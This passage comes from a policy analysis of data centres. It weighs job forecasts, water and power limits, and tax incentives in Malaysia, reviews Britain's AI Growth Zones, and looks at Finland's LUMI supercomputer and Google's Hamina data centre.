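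Meyer and colleagues are more optimistic about construction. They estimate that developers spend about 70 per cent of its cost locally. But they put that cost at only $8m to $10m per MW, which must exclude most of the computing hardware. Their local share may also include money that a Malaysian contractor then spends on an imported generator.

### How data centres affect economic growth

Malaysia's economy grew by 5.5 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, down from 6 per cent in the second. The central bank expects growth above 5 per cent in 2026 and between 4.2 and 5.2 per cent in 2027, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia’s GDP expands 5.5% on tech boom, even as wage gains lag* (2026).

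Data centres contributed to this growth. Non-residential building and civil engineering grew by 16.7 per cent and the information and communication sector by 8.7 per cent, according to AsiaOne's *Data centre boom powers Malaysia's Q3 GDP to 5.5% expansion, DOSM says* (2026). Investment in machinery and equipment rose by 12.7 per cent, but that figure is a poor measure of the benefit. Buying $3bn of foreign servers adds $3bn to both investment and imports. Imports are subtracted when GDP is calculated, so the purchase itself does not raise GDP.

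Rising imports helped reduce Malaysia's current-account surplus in 2025. The surplus, which mainly reflects trade and income from abroad, fell from RM16.7bn in the first quarter to RM300m in the second, according to The Star's *Growth still steady, says BNM governor* (2025). VietnamPlus' *Malaysia invests in data centres to boost exports* reports that the central bank's governor, Abdul Rasheed Ghaffour, attributed the rise in imports mainly to data-centre construction and upgrades.

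He expected exports of computing services to make up for some of this later. These exports reached RM10.7bn in the first nine months of 2025, well above the year before, according to The Star's *Bank Negara cautiously optimistic on FDI inflow into Malaysian in 2026* (2025). He also warned that data centres use a lot of energy and water and employ relatively few people directly.

### What the forecast of 190,000 jobs counts

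AMRO finds that most data centres have only 30 to 50 permanent staff. Meyer and colleagues forecast that the industry could create 130,000 to 190,000 "permanent jobs" in Malaysia by 2030. BCG presented the study jointly with DayOne, which would benefit from public support for the industry.

The forecast includes much more than permanent work at data centres. The summary calls the jobs permanent, but the main text acknowledges that many of them will come during construction. A chart divides the total into three groups, which appear to be:

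- 75,000 to 115,000 jobs in construction
- 30,000 to 40,000 jobs in operating data centres
- 25,000 to 35,000 jobs from suppliers moving production to Malaysia

The total also includes jobs at suppliers and jobs that depend on workers' spending, which Meyer and colleagues estimated with an input-output model. Construction accounts for about three-fifths of the total, and those jobs depend on continued building, as in Virginia. The forecast also assumes 4.2 to 6.1 GW of capacity, including projects that will not be finished by 2030, while AMRO expects 3 to 4 GW by 2029.

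A simple estimate of permanent staff gives a much smaller number. Malaysia has 187 operating and planned data centres, 76 of them in Johor, according to Pinsent Masons' *What the numbers tell us about Malaysia's data centre boom*. With 50 permanent staff each, they would employ about 9,400 people. Chandler reports that larger sites may have as many as 200, but even if every site had that many, the total would be only 37,400.

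The Asia-Pacific Data Center Association, an industry group, expects data centres to support 30,900 Malaysian jobs by 2030, up from 4,400 in 2024, according to TechNode Global. BCG's forecast is four to six times as high.

Official figures for skilled jobs are smaller still. Bernama reports that the trade ministry counted 3,693 such jobs from data-centre investment between 2021 and July 2024. The government approved RM114.7bn of investment in data centres and cloud services from 2021 to 2023. BusinessToday's *Data Centre Expansion In Malaysia* (2024) links this to about 2,325 high-value jobs, or RM49m (roughly $12m) per job. Some approved projects had not yet opened, so the number of jobs should rise.

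### Who makes the racks and cooling equipment

Malaysia's established metal industry makes most of the simple server racks that small colocation sites use. Large cloud companies usually want integrated racks, which arrive with computers, power controls and cooling already installed. AMRO finds that Malaysia either imports these or gets them from foreign-owned factories in the country, such as those of Taiwan's Wiwynn and the American company Supermicro.

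The Klang Valley's small data centres may therefore buy a larger share of their equipment from Malaysian firms than Johor's large ones do. Johor's growth has increased demand mainly for products that Malaysian firms do not yet make.

Foreign factories can still be a first step. Wiwynn has planned a rack plant in Johor costing RM68m (about $16m), according to Meyer and colleagues. The plant would cost less than two of the Nvidia racks in Foxconn's estimate, which suggests that it will add only a small part of each rack's value. Another Taiwanese company, FIC, makes parts in Johor for optical modules, which connect servers to fibre-optic cables.

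Cooling shows less sign of progress. Meyer and colleagues list cooling systems among Malaysia's imports, and AMRO names no Malaysian manufacturer. DayOne's foreign suppliers have announced RM1bn of investment in factories and service centres, but these would also be foreign-owned.

The best evidence of industrial upgrading would be Malaysian companies selling parts to Wiwynn or Supermicro and then winning customers elsewhere, as Costa Rican suppliers did. Malaysia's chip exports, which nearly doubled in a year to RM136bn in the third quarter of 2026, are not evidence of such upgrading, because the chip industry was well established before Johor's boom and some of its recent work, such as Intel's assembly, moved there from factories closing in other countries.

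Malaysia's government is trying to increase local purchasing. Tengku Zafrul, chairman of the national investment agency, said it was imposing conditions of up to 40 per cent local content, according to The Star's *Data centres generate wider indirect economic spillover benefits* (2026). If products from foreign-owned factories in Johor count as local, a developer could meet the conditions without buying much from Malaysian companies.

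### Training in Johor and jobs in Singapore

Data-centre jobs pay well by Malaysian standards. Entry-level workers earn RM3,000 to RM7,000 a month and senior staff can earn up to RM30,000, while the national median wage is RM2,793, according to BusinessToday's *Data Centres Offer Jobs Paying Up To RM30,000 A Month, Says Gobind* (2026).

Pay is much higher in Singapore than in Johor. According to Fulcrum's *Johor’s Data Centres*, Johor's talent council started a course in March 2025 to fill 200 technician vacancies at RM3,500 to RM4,000 a month, or about $790 to $900. Jobs in Singapore for people with similar training started at about $2,700 a month. Around 60 per cent of the 1.8 million Malaysians who work abroad work in Singapore, and a new special economic zone makes it easier for skilled workers to cross the border.

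Workers who commute from Johor to Singapore can still spend their wages at home, but Malaysian employers lose those workers' skills. AMRO counts Singapore's specialists as an advantage for Johor's data centres. Relying on them may help the operators, but it also gives Malaysian technicians fewer chances to practise the most difficult repairs.

Fulcrum finds more demand for skills in construction. Developers want to finish a data centre in about a year, so designers use building information modelling, software that combines detailed plans of a building's structure, wiring and pipes in one 3D model. Workers can use these modelling skills on other buildings. The head of MTTC, a private college in Johor that teaches them, told Fulcrum that all its two-year diploma graduates had found jobs.

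This figure covers every kind of employer, not just data centres, and the college has an interest in reporting it. Colleges like MTTC have also signed long-term contracts to supply graduates to companies in Singapore. The director of a modelling firm in Malaysia said demand was high but clients were unwilling to pay, which makes it harder for local employers to match Singapore's wages.

### How much water cooling uses

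AMRO estimates that every 100 MW of capacity needs about 4.2 million litres of water a day. Almost all the electricity that a data centre uses turns into heat. A cooling tower removes this heat by evaporating water, and each litre carries away about 0.67 kilowatt-hours. For a site that draws a constant 100 MW:

- heat to remove: 100,000 kW × 24 hours = 2.4m kilowatt-hours a day
- water evaporated: 2.4m ÷ 0.67 = about 3.6m litres a day

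The tower also has to drain some water to stop minerals building up, which probably explains most of the remaining 0.6m litres. AMRO's estimate therefore fits a site that runs at full power all day and removes all its heat by evaporation. If it ran at the Irish average of 57 per cent of capacity, the same site would need about 2.4m litres.

Johor's households use 904m litres of water a day, or about 226 litres for each of about 4 million people. At that rate, 4.2m litres would supply nearly 19,000 people for a day. AMRO compares that volume to the daily use of 10,000 people, or 420 litres each.

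A different cooling design can greatly reduce the use of treated water. The table starts with AMRO's figure of 4.2m litres. The other amounts are estimates based on that figure and the share of heat that each design removes by evaporation.

| Cooling design | Treated water a day for 100 MW | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling towers using treated water | About 4.2m litres | Takes water from the public supply |
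| Hybrid system that evaporates water for half the heat | About 2.1m litres | Needs two kinds of equipment |
| Dry coolers, which blow outside air over pipes | Close to zero | Use more electricity, especially in hot weather |
| Cooling towers using recycled water | Close to zero | Need a treatment plant and separate pipes |

In 2025 Johor began to reject applications that relied on what Nikkei Asia calls "liquid cooling". Such cooling need not use much water, because the liquid that carries heat away from the chips can circulate in a closed loop, as in Abilene. Water use depends mainly on how the heat leaves the building. Dry coolers would save water in Johor, but the hot climate makes them less efficient. If they raised a 100 MW site's electricity use by 10 per cent, the site would need another 10 MW from the grid.

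### Johor's water limits and the move to recycled water

Johor's 19 operating data centres asked for 73.1m litres of treated water a day, and the state approved 21.3m, according to EconoTimes' *Johor Says Data Centers Use 1.05% of Treated Water Output* (2026). The approved amount is about 1 per cent of the state's daily treated-water output of 2,034m litres and 3.4 per cent of what industry uses.

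At AMRO's rate, 21.3m litres would cool only about 510 MW. Johor probably had 700 to 800 MW in operation at the end of 2025, if it still had about 80 per cent of national capacity. Its data centres must use less treated water per MW than AMRO assumes, perhaps because they run below full power, use other cooling designs or have recycled water.

Future demand is a bigger concern. If companies built all 5.3 GW and cooled it as AMRO assumes, the data centres would need about 223m litres of water a day, or 11 per cent of the state's current output. Meyer and colleagues estimate that 4.2 GW would need 200m litres "annually", but they almost certainly meant daily, because AMRO's rate gives 176m litres a day for the same capacity.

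Johor's government denies that data centres have drained its reservoirs. Mohamad Fazli Mohamad Salleh, the state official responsible for infrastructure, told lawmakers in November 2026 that drought and El Niño had lowered six dams. All 19 data centres get their treated water from plants on the Johor River, not from those dams, which supports his explanation. But the plants' average output is a poor guide to how much water the river can spare during a long drought.

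Officials want data centres to rely less on the public water supply. Operators that need more water for cooling must seek it from a separate source, Johor Special Water, according to Berita Harian's *Johor hadkan bekalan air pusat data pada 1.05 peratus* (2026). Mohd Ali's *Johor kaji pusat data guna air terawat daripada sungai tercemar* (2026) reports that the state is also studying the use of treated water from polluted rivers. Sedenak Tech Park, Johor's largest data-centre complex, already has its own reclaimed-water plant.

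Recycled water suits cooling towers, which do not need drinking water. But the plants and pipes take time to build, and a state that pays for them takes the risk that the data centres will not come. Johor is also building three ordinary water-supply facilities, and the state expects the first phase to open by June 2027.

### Approval rules and electricity tariffs

Malaysia first competed for data centres by making them easier to build, then added restrictions as demand for electricity and water grew.

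| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| April 2024 | Johor creates a committee of 20 agencies to review power, water and efficiency before a developer can seek planning permission |
| June to October 2024 | Developers submit applications in Johor, and the state rejects about 30 per cent of them |
| November 2024 | National guidelines limit sites to commercial and industrial land and require buffer zones near homes |
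| December 2024 | National guidelines set measures of energy, carbon and water efficiency |
| July 2025 | New tariffs raise data centres' electricity bills by an estimated 10 to 14 per cent; a national framework covers new sites and expansions |
| February 2026 | Malaysia starts to restrict new data centres that are not for AI |

AMRO says most of the 2024 rejections occurred because developers failed to show that they would use resources sustainably. The new tariffs would raise a typical site's operating costs by about 7 to 11 per cent, if electricity makes up 70 to 80 per cent of those costs. For the 100 MW example, the increase is roughly $6m to $8m a year. This is far less than the cost of a long delay, so the tariffs are unlikely to drive many developers away.

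The February 2026 restriction is harder to justify on environmental grounds. AMRO (2026) reports that Malaysia introduced it because data centres use so much electricity and water, but AI sites also use a lot of both. The rule reserves scarce capacity for AI and may not reduce total demand. It could also exclude the smaller sites that serve Malaysian companies and use locally made racks.

Electricity may become as great a limit as water. By December 2024 data-centre developers had applied for more than 11 GW of power, equal to about 40 per cent of Peninsular Malaysia's generating capacity. The country plans to add 6 to 8 GW of gas power by 2030 while closing coal plants. Developers often apply for more than they build, but the new gas plants could not supply all of these projects.

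The federal and state governments share responsibility for these limits. States control water, and the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament in October 2026 that some had promised it to data centres without checking how much they had (Alhadjri, *Johari warns states against overcommitting water for data centres*, 2026). Residents' protests in Johor in 2026 were the first against a data centre in Malaysia, according to *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (AsiaOne, 2026). In November the state's chief minister promised not to sacrifice residents' welfare for investment (Berita Harian, *Kesejahteraan penduduk Johor tidak dikorbankan demi pelaburan*, 2026).

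### Conditions for tax incentives

Malaysia ties some of its tax breaks to local employment and suppliers. Under its main scheme for digital infrastructure, a new company can choose between a tax rate of 10 or 15 per cent and an investment tax allowance. The allowance lets it deduct 60 or 100 per cent of its capital spending from taxable income, on top of the usual deductions. Existing companies can deduct 30 or 60 per cent.

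The size of the tax break depends on several conditions, including how much the company invests, how many full-time local staff it employs, whether it helps to develop local suppliers, and whether it adopts green technology. Malaysia's standard company tax rate is 24 per cent. If all $4.4bn of spending on the 100 MW example qualified, the allowance could save the owner:

- at 60 per cent: $4.4bn × 60% × 24% = $634m
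- at 100 per cent: $4.4bn × 100% × 24% = $1,056m

The higher rate could be worth another $422m if the owner had enough taxable profit to use the whole allowance. That gives the government strong leverage over the company.

For a site with 50 permanent staff, the extra $422m would come to more than $8m per job. The requirement to develop suppliers could benefit many more people, especially if it helped Malaysian firms learn to make cooling equipment or integrated racks. A company that only ran training workshops for suppliers and kept importing its equipment would do much less to justify the larger tax break.

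## Britain's AI Growth Zones: job forecasts and national aims

Britain is at an earlier stage than Malaysia. Companies have not yet built most of the large AI data centres they have announced, so the debate is mainly about forecasts. In January 2025 the government introduced AI Growth Zones, areas where it helps developers build large AI sites faster. It has since chosen five, each of which must be able to support at least 500 MW. Ministers expect the zones to create more than 15,000 jobs and make Britain less dependent on computing abroad.

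The government also wants to move the industry beyond London. Britain had 348 working data centres at the end of 2025, 218 of them in London, according to *Mapping the UK's data centres build-out* (2026), a study by the trade-policy research centre CITP. The 348 centres had a total capacity of about 2 GW. The government thinks the country will need 6 GW for AI by 2030.

### What a developer gets

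The most valuable benefit of AI Growth Zone status is probably a faster grid connection. Under the plans in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025), a zone can get priority for capacity freed when another project leaves the connection queue. Grid operators will also be able to reserve capacity for a zone at a particular connection point. The government is looking at ways for developers to build their own high-voltage lines instead of waiting for the network company.

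The Department says the whole package could bring power to a site up to five years sooner. The Carnegie study suggests that owners value such a time saving more than tax breaks.

Planning help applies mainly in England. Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues (2026) explain in *Data centres*, a House of Commons Library briefing, that councils there must now give substantial weight to the national need for data centres. Ministers can also take over applications and decide them, and a £4.5m national team of specialists advises councils that have never dealt with such a large project.

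From April 2027, data centres in some zones will also get cheaper electricity. The discount will be up to £24 per megawatt-hour (1,000 kilowatt-hours) in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in the North East, and the government will review it in 2030. Scottish wind farms sometimes produce more power than the lines to the south can carry, and the grid operator then pays some of them to switch off. A data centre near the wind farms can use that power and reduce these payments, and the government plans to pass the savings on to its owner. The government says other customers will pay nothing extra. But a data centre also needs power on calm days, when there is no surplus, so the saving depends on how often the lines are full.

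For a 500 MW site in Scotland that ran at full power all year, the discount would be worth:

500 MW × 8,760 hours × £24 = £105m a year

The Department expects a saving of up to £80m, which implies that the site uses about three-quarters of its capacity. At the same rate, a site in the North East would save about £47m. If it had 400 staff, the saving would be about £117,000 a year for each job.

These discounts are small compared with the gap between British and American electricity prices. Clark and colleagues cite the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, which found that powering a data centre costs four times as much in Britain as in the United States. At four times Epoch AI's American price, British electricity would cost roughly £250 per megawatt-hour, so the North East discount would cut the bill by only about 6 per cent.

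### What the host area gets

The government will give each zone up to £5m at first, for local schemes that support research and start-ups and help businesses adopt AI. In England, councils will also keep all the growth in business rates, a tax on commercial property, for 25 years. The Department expects this to bring in £5m to £10m a year for each finished site, or £125m to £250m over that period. Loudoun County earns far more from its data centres, partly because it taxes the servers as well as the buildings.

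Only the North East zone qualifies for both the electricity discount and the business-rates scheme, while the two Welsh zones qualify for neither. Woodgate reports in *Data centres in Wales* that Adam Price, a Welsh cabinet minister, considers it crucial that Wales benefits from hosting data centres.

Lanarkshire, in Scotland, has been promised the largest local benefits. techUK's *Lanarkshire announced as next AI Growth Zone* (2026) describes a community fund of up to £543m over 15 years, which could pay for training, public services and help with living costs. The full amount would average about £36m a year, but the actual figure could be much less.

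In October 2026 John Healey, the chancellor, used his Budget to announce new conditions that apply beyond the zones (Woollacott, 2026, *Data Centre Covenant*). Under HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), developers of "strategic" data centres must meet five tests to qualify for faster grid connections. They must agree a plan for local investment, use energy and water efficiently, and create jobs that last beyond construction. The tests are voluntary for other developers. Kat Jones of Action to Protect Rural Scotland, which coordinates campaigns against data centres, called the covenant "completely lacking in teeth" (Alexander, 2026, *'Completely lacking in teeth'*).

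### Progress in the five zones

Dods Political Intelligence's *Do AI Growth Zones Deliver Locally?* reviewed the programme in September 2026 and found uneven progress. The table also draws on planning records and company announcements.

| Zone | Announced | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Culham, Oxfordshire | January 2025 | One relevant planning permission in the district during 2025 |
| North East (Blyth and Cobalt Park) | September 2025 | Plans for the first two buildings at Blyth; OpenAI's project at Cobalt Park paused |
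| North Wales (Anglesey and Trawsfynydd) | November 2025 | Dods names no project that has moved forward |
| South Wales (around Bridgend) | Late 2025 | First customer announced, at a campus in Newport |
| Lanarkshire | January 2026 | One data centre expanding and a second on the way |

Lanarkshire has made the most visible progress. In August 2026 its developer, DataVita, secured £300m from a group of lenders, according to the Cabinet Office's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* (2026). The National Wealth Fund, a public investment body, guaranteed £202m of this, so taxpayers carry much of the risk. At Epoch AI's estimate of $14m per MW for everything except computing hardware, £300m would pay for roughly 30 MW. The zone's backers have promised £8.2bn of investment in total.

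The best-known setback is the pause of Stargate UK, a project OpenAI announced in September 2025 with Nvidia and the British AI cloud company Nscale. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* presented it as part of a programme to help governments build "sovereign AI capabilities". OpenAI planned to consider using up to 8,000 GPUs in early 2026, and perhaps 31,000 later, at several sites including Cobalt Park. It paused the project in April 2026. It told Quartz that it would go ahead when regulation and energy costs allowed long-term investment. Computer Weekly reports that OpenAI's concerns about regulation included copyright.

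Another Nscale project, a £2bn data centre at Loughton in Essex, is outside the zones and has had the kind of delay they are supposed to prevent. *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (Ingham, 2026) reports that Microsoft withdrew in October 2026, after the site's grid connection had slipped to the 2030s. Nscale says it still intends to build there.

The government's growth minister said in November that construction would continue, and described data centres as "essential infrastructure" (Chen (2026), in *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction*).

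### How 400 jobs at Blyth became 4,000

An earlier start-up, Britishvolt, planned to make car batteries in Blyth and promised 3,000 jobs, but it collapsed in January 2023 and about 250 people lost their jobs. Corner (2026) recounts in *Is Blyth's data centre another false dawn?* that a rescue by an Australian company failed, and that receivers sold the site to the American investment company Blackstone in 2024. Corner argues that Northumberland needs industries that grow from within.

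Blackstone's data-centre company, QTS, now plans a £10bn campus of up to ten buildings on the site, at Cambois. Ministers said it would create 4,000 jobs. When Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, asked where the figure came from, the government named Northumberland County Council. The campaign group Foxglove, working with the Financial Times, then asked the council the same question in a freedom-of-information request. The council had got the figure from QTS, which was seeking the council's permission to build.

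Clark and colleagues put the number of full-time jobs on site at 400, or £25m of investment for each job. If both figures are right, nine in ten of the 4,000 jobs would go to builders, suppliers and others who will not work at the finished campus. The figure of 400 is plausible, since it works out at 40 people per building and a typical building in Virginia has about 50, including contractors.

The government then said that the South Wales zone would also create 5,000 jobs, and told Foxglove that it had reached this number by "conservatively scaling projected jobs" from Cambois. If one in ten of the South Wales jobs were also on site, the zone would have 500 permanent posts.

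The government forecasts 3,450 jobs in North Wales and 3,400 in Lanarkshire. Adding the 4,000 and the 5,000 gives 15,850, close to the official national total of more than 15,000. If the government reached its total this way, more than half of it depends on one developer's estimate.

In February 2026 an MP asked the government to split the total into construction, permanent, remote and indirect jobs. Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible, gave no breakdown (Narayan (2026), in *AI Growth Zones*). In a second answer the next month, he said the figures came from project teams and were "projections rather than firm forecasts". He expected the full number of jobs by the early 2030s. His department had no consistent data on how long the jobs would last, and no comprehensive count of those that already existed, because the projects were at an early stage.

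That is a fair reason for not having counted jobs, but not for publishing a total without asking developers how many jobs are permanent. Developers need that number to plan their buildings, and QTS evidently had one for Blyth.

### Lanarkshire and Teesside

techUK reports that about 800 of the 3,400 jobs forecast for Lanarkshire will be "high-value AI roles" in research, engineering and data-centre operations. It does not break down the other 2,600, many of which are probably in construction. The partners also promise at least 50 apprenticeships.

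Eight hundred jobs at a 500 MW site would be 1.6 per MW, about three times the rate that Crusoe and its partners promised in Abilene. Research jobs could explain the difference, but a data centre does not need researchers nearby, so those jobs depend on other employers choosing to come. Dell is moving its Scottish team to an office park in the zone, but any staff who transfer from another Scottish office will not add to employment in Scotland.

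Location will affect how many indirect jobs appear. Fontanelli and colleagues studied 280 French commuting zones between 2011 and 2022 and, according to CITP, found gains in construction and advanced business services, mostly in metropolitan areas and highly skilled occupations. Lanarkshire, next to Glasgow, is better placed to gain indirect jobs than Anglesey, a largely rural island.

On Teesside, the dispute is about permanent jobs. *Experts claim Teesside data centre job figures 80 per cent lower* (Alexander, 2026) compared developers' claims for three data centres, on Teesside and in Blyth, with a model by Shon Hiatt and Angela Ryu of the University of Southern California. The model predicted 80 per cent fewer operating jobs, with a few dozen at each site rather than the hundreds developers claim.

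Hiatt and Ryu built their model for the United States, and it may underestimate jobs at large campuses. A cut of 80 per cent would leave Blyth with 80 staff, or eight per building if QTS completes all ten. AMRO found far more, 30 to 50, at most of Malaysia's data centres. A few dozen staff, however, is close to what other countries report for a single building.

Teesside is not one of the five zones, but developers are planning very large sites there. Digital Reef and Sembcorp received planning permission for a 280 MW data centre at Wilton in October 2026. A proposed £10bn scheme near Stockton caused a public row the next month, and developers dropped other plans in the area the same week. National Grid intends to open a substation to serve Teesside's data centres by the end of 2029, with an initial capacity of about 1.4 GW (Woollacott, 2026, *National Grid plans massive new substation to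 support Teesside data center plans*).

### Whether zone status speeds up planning

The property data firm Search Acumen used freedom-of-information requests to count relevant planning permissions in some of the zones. Data Centre Review's *AI Growth Zones yet to accelerate planning activity, FOI data suggests* reported the results in August 2026.

| Council area | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
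| South Oxfordshire, which includes Culham | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| North Tyneside, which includes Cobalt Park | | 4 | 10 |

Neither trend is much evidence of the policy's effect. Permissions in South Oxfordshire were already falling before Culham became a zone. In North Tyneside, many of the projects were in the planning system before the government announced the zone in September 2025. The tally also counts a small extension the same as a 500 MW campus, and leaves out schemes that developers are still preparing.

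Andrew Lloyd, who runs Search Acumen, said the data offered "no reassurance" to developers hoping zone status would speed up consent. He suggested developers might be waiting for firm grid connections, clearer policy and customers before paying planning fees. The delay at Culham is worrying because a lack of electricity does not easily explain it, as a closed fusion experiment left the site with a strong power supply.

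Even a rise in permissions would not show that the zones caused it. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* (2025) warned the government against using the zones as a label for projects that would happen anyway. Blyth may be an example, since Blackstone bought the land for a data centre in 2024, before the zones existed. Wilton obtained permission without zone status. A better test would compare progress in the zones with that at similar sites the government assessed but did not choose.

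Research on older schemes is not encouraging either. A review by the What Works Centre for Local Economic Growth, cited by Dods Political Intelligence, found mixed evidence that enterprise zones, which offer tax and planning advantages, help local residents into work.

### Ownership, law and access

Narayan (2025) told Parliament that being "an AI maker, rather than an AI taker" was a critical goal of industrial policy. But few of the companies building in the zones are British. Blackstone owns the Blyth site. In Newport, the American developer Vantage provides the building and Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, will install the computers. DataVita in Lanarkshire is British, but its cloud partner, CoreWeave, is American. Nscale is also British, but OpenAI was to be the main user of Stargate UK and Nvidia was to supply the chips.

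Ownership and control in the zones follow the national pattern. CITP counted 117 data-centre operators in Britain, but ten groups control about three-fifths of the capacity, and global companies own or control almost all of it.

British planning, safety and data-protection law applies at every site, but under the CLOUD Act of 2018 American authorities can order American companies to hand over data they control, even if the data are in Britain. *Data centres at the intersection of sovereignty and innovation*, by the British law firm Macfarlanes, lists protection from foreign subpoenas among the reasons to process sensitive data in a "sovereign" environment, but locating the machines in Britain does not provide that protection if an American company runs them.

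The European Union is considering rules that favour European control of cloud services. CITP warns that copying the strictest of these would restrict Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which run a large share of British capacity, and could slow the government's AI plans. It suggests that Britain follow the EU on sustainability and on customers' ability to switch providers, but be more cautious about ownership.

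The government could also secure access to computing without owning it by requiring companies to reserve some for British users, but its 2025 plan for the zones does not require this. DataVita says customers have already contracted for every megawatt of its current project, so a British start-up would have to rent from one of them. The Tony Blair Institute recommended that the government commit to buying capacity in advance and run a competition to give researchers and start-ups access. Researchers also have a separate public programme, the AI Research Resource, which includes the Isambard-AI supercomputer and is part of the spending of up to £2bn set out in the government's *UK Compute Roadmap*.

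### The case for having data centres in Britain

Supporters of the zones argue that a data centre's location matters even if a foreign company owns it. HM Treasury says the health service and the armed forces cannot rely entirely on overseas computers, and that domestic capacity would give the government more options if computing became scarce worldwide. The Tony Blair Institute adds that some data are too sensitive to send abroad, and that essential services need local control to keep running.

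A hospital could still reach a data centre in Britain if an undersea cable failed. In a crisis, Parliament could also pass emergency laws that would apply to that data centre but not to one in Texas.

Siting a data centre in Britain offers less protection in a dispute with the owner's home government, which could order the company to withdraw software, spare parts or technical support. The zones therefore protect Britain better against accidents than against political pressure from an ally. The British government accepts some dependence on allies. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology calls its approach "pragmatic not isolationist" and expects allies to host some of Britain's AI computing.

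The growth zones would not make Britain a maker of AI. The Tony Blair Institute thinks the country should not try to train the most advanced models, because it lacks the money, land and energy, and should instead focus on using AI widely. Under that strategy, the zones would make Britain's use of AI more secure. Macfarlanes points out that a country with enough computing power to use AI but not to train it would be building around foreign models.

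The government's other route is to make Britain hard to replace in a few parts of the supply chain. It describes this aim in *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*, and its *UK AI Hardware Plan*, published in June 2026, promises support for British chip companies. The covenant connects this aim to data centres by asking developers to prioritise British suppliers and contribute to British AI hardware. A large order from a data centre could give a young chip company its first demanding customer, much as multinationals did for Costa Rican suppliers. Whether such orders follow will depend on how strictly ministers apply the covenant when a developer wants to use Nvidia chips.

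## Finland: a public supercomputer and a private data centre in two former paper towns

Two Finnish towns lost their paper mills in 2008, and both mills now house computers. Kajaani, in the north-east, hosts LUMI, a supercomputer paid for by the European Union and a group of countries. It follows the same public model as Britain's Isambard-AI. Google owns a data centre in Hamina, on the south coast. Private companies owned almost all the computers in the earlier cases, so Kajaani is a chance to see whether public ownership does more for local skills.

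### The two sites

UPM closed its paper mill in Kajaani, and four years later CSC, a non-profit company owned by the Finnish state and universities, moved in. CSC had outgrown its old site near Helsinki, and the mill offered industrial buildings and renewable power. The LUMI supercomputer opened there in 2022. In Hamina, Google bought the former paper mill in 2009 and started operating its data centre there in September 2011, according to the Associated Press's *Google to expand its Finnish data center* (2012).

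| | LUMI in Kajaani | Google in Hamina |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body; CSC runs it | Google |
| Cost | About €200m | About €4.5bn so far |
| Capacity | 7.1 MW | Not disclosed |
| Jobs lost at the mill | More than 500 | About 450 |
| Permanent jobs now | Perhaps 15 | About 400 |
| Power | Hydropower | Grid power, mostly matched by carbon-free contracts |
| Share of the town's district heating | Up to 20 per cent | 80 per cent |

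LUMI's cost comes from its website, and its capacity from the trade magazine DCD. The figure of 15 jobs is only an estimate, based on Ireland's rate of 2.1 operating jobs per MW. Google's spending and staff numbers come from The Asia Business Daily's *Ⅱ. Finland’s Eco-Friendly Data Center, a Partner in Urban Transformation*, a report on a visit to Hamina in July 2026.

Hamina now has nearly as many data-centre jobs as it lost at the mill, but this took 18 years. Google had 90 staff there in 2012, after a first phase that cost €200m. Its investment has since grown more than twentyfold, while its staff has grown between four- and fivefold. The 400 workers include security guards and caterers as well as technicians. A paper mill also buys wood from forest owners and pays hauliers to deliver it, so it probably supports more work nearby than a data centre with the same number of staff.

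A city official told The Asia Business Daily that data centres could eventually create up to 10,000 jobs. Hamina, which has about 20,000 inhabitants, would need 25 data centres with as many staff as Google's has now to provide 10,000 jobs.

### Heating homes with servers

A data centre's waste heat is usually not hot enough to heat a town. In Hamina, three large heat pumps raise it to more than 85°C, and pipes carry it to buildings across the town. The local energy company started the system in November 2025 and gets the heat from Google for free. The heat is enough for the whole network from spring to autumn, and in winter the company also burns wood chips. Its chief executive says that heating costs have fallen and that rises in fuel prices now barely affect the town.

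The pumps have a capacity of 7.5 MW. If they deliver three units of heat for each unit of electricity, a typical ratio, then 5 MW comes from Google's servers and 2.5 MW from electricity that the energy company buys. A 100 MW data centre running at the Irish average of 57 per cent of capacity would give off about 57 MW of heat, enough for eleven towns like Hamina. Most of the heat from a large campus therefore has no buyer unless a big city is nearby. Reusing the heat also requires a district-heating network. These are common in Finland but would be of little use in Johor.

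The benefit in Kajaani is less certain. According to CSC slides on the website of the European research network GÉANT, waste heat covers 20 per cent of the town's yearly district heating. LUMI's page mentions only "hundreds of households". That seems like a smaller share in a town of about 36,000 people, though shops and offices may use some of the heat.

### Who gets time on LUMI

LUMI's users log in over a network and rarely need to visit Kajaani. EuroHPC controls half of the computing time, because the EU paid half of the cost. It holds competitions in which experts judge proposals from researchers and companies across Europe. The countries that paid the other half divide the remaining time in proportion to their contributions, and each chooses its own projects:

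a country's share = 50 per cent × its contribution ÷ all the countries' contributions

Finland contributed about €50m of the participating countries' €100m, which gives it roughly a quarter of LUMI's computing time. Finnish researchers can win more time in EuroHPC's competitions. Up to a fifth of LUMI's capacity is open to companies. A successful project receives a fixed number of GPU-hours, and its jobs wait in the same queue as everyone else's.

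This system spreads access widely, which helps build skill because many groups get practice. It also means no group can use the whole machine for months, the way a company can use its own data centre.

### From open models to the sale of Silo AI

LUMI has about 12,000 GPUs from the American chip maker AMD. When LUMI opened, most AI developers used Nvidia's chips, so its first users had to adapt their software. One of them, the language-technology group TurkuNLP at the University of Turku, released FinGPT in 2023. FinGPT is a family of Finnish language models with up to 13 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training.

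TurkuNLP then worked with Silo AI, a Helsinki company that had mainly built AI systems for business clients. Together they trained Poro, a 34-billion-parameter model, on 512 of LUMI's GPUs. There was too little Finnish text to train a model of that size well, so they added English text and computer code. Poro handled Finnish much better than earlier models had. In 2024 they followed it with Viking, which also covered Swedish, Norwegian, Danish and Icelandic. They released both models under open licences, so anyone could use and change them.

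Groups outside Finland trained language models on LUMI too. The University of Oslo built Norwegian models, and the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, used LUMI for part of its OLMo project.

In July 2024 AMD agreed to buy Silo AI, which had around 300 specialists, for about $665m. When it announced the purchase, AMD mentioned the specialists' experience of training large models on LUMI. Few other teams had used so many AMD chips for this work.

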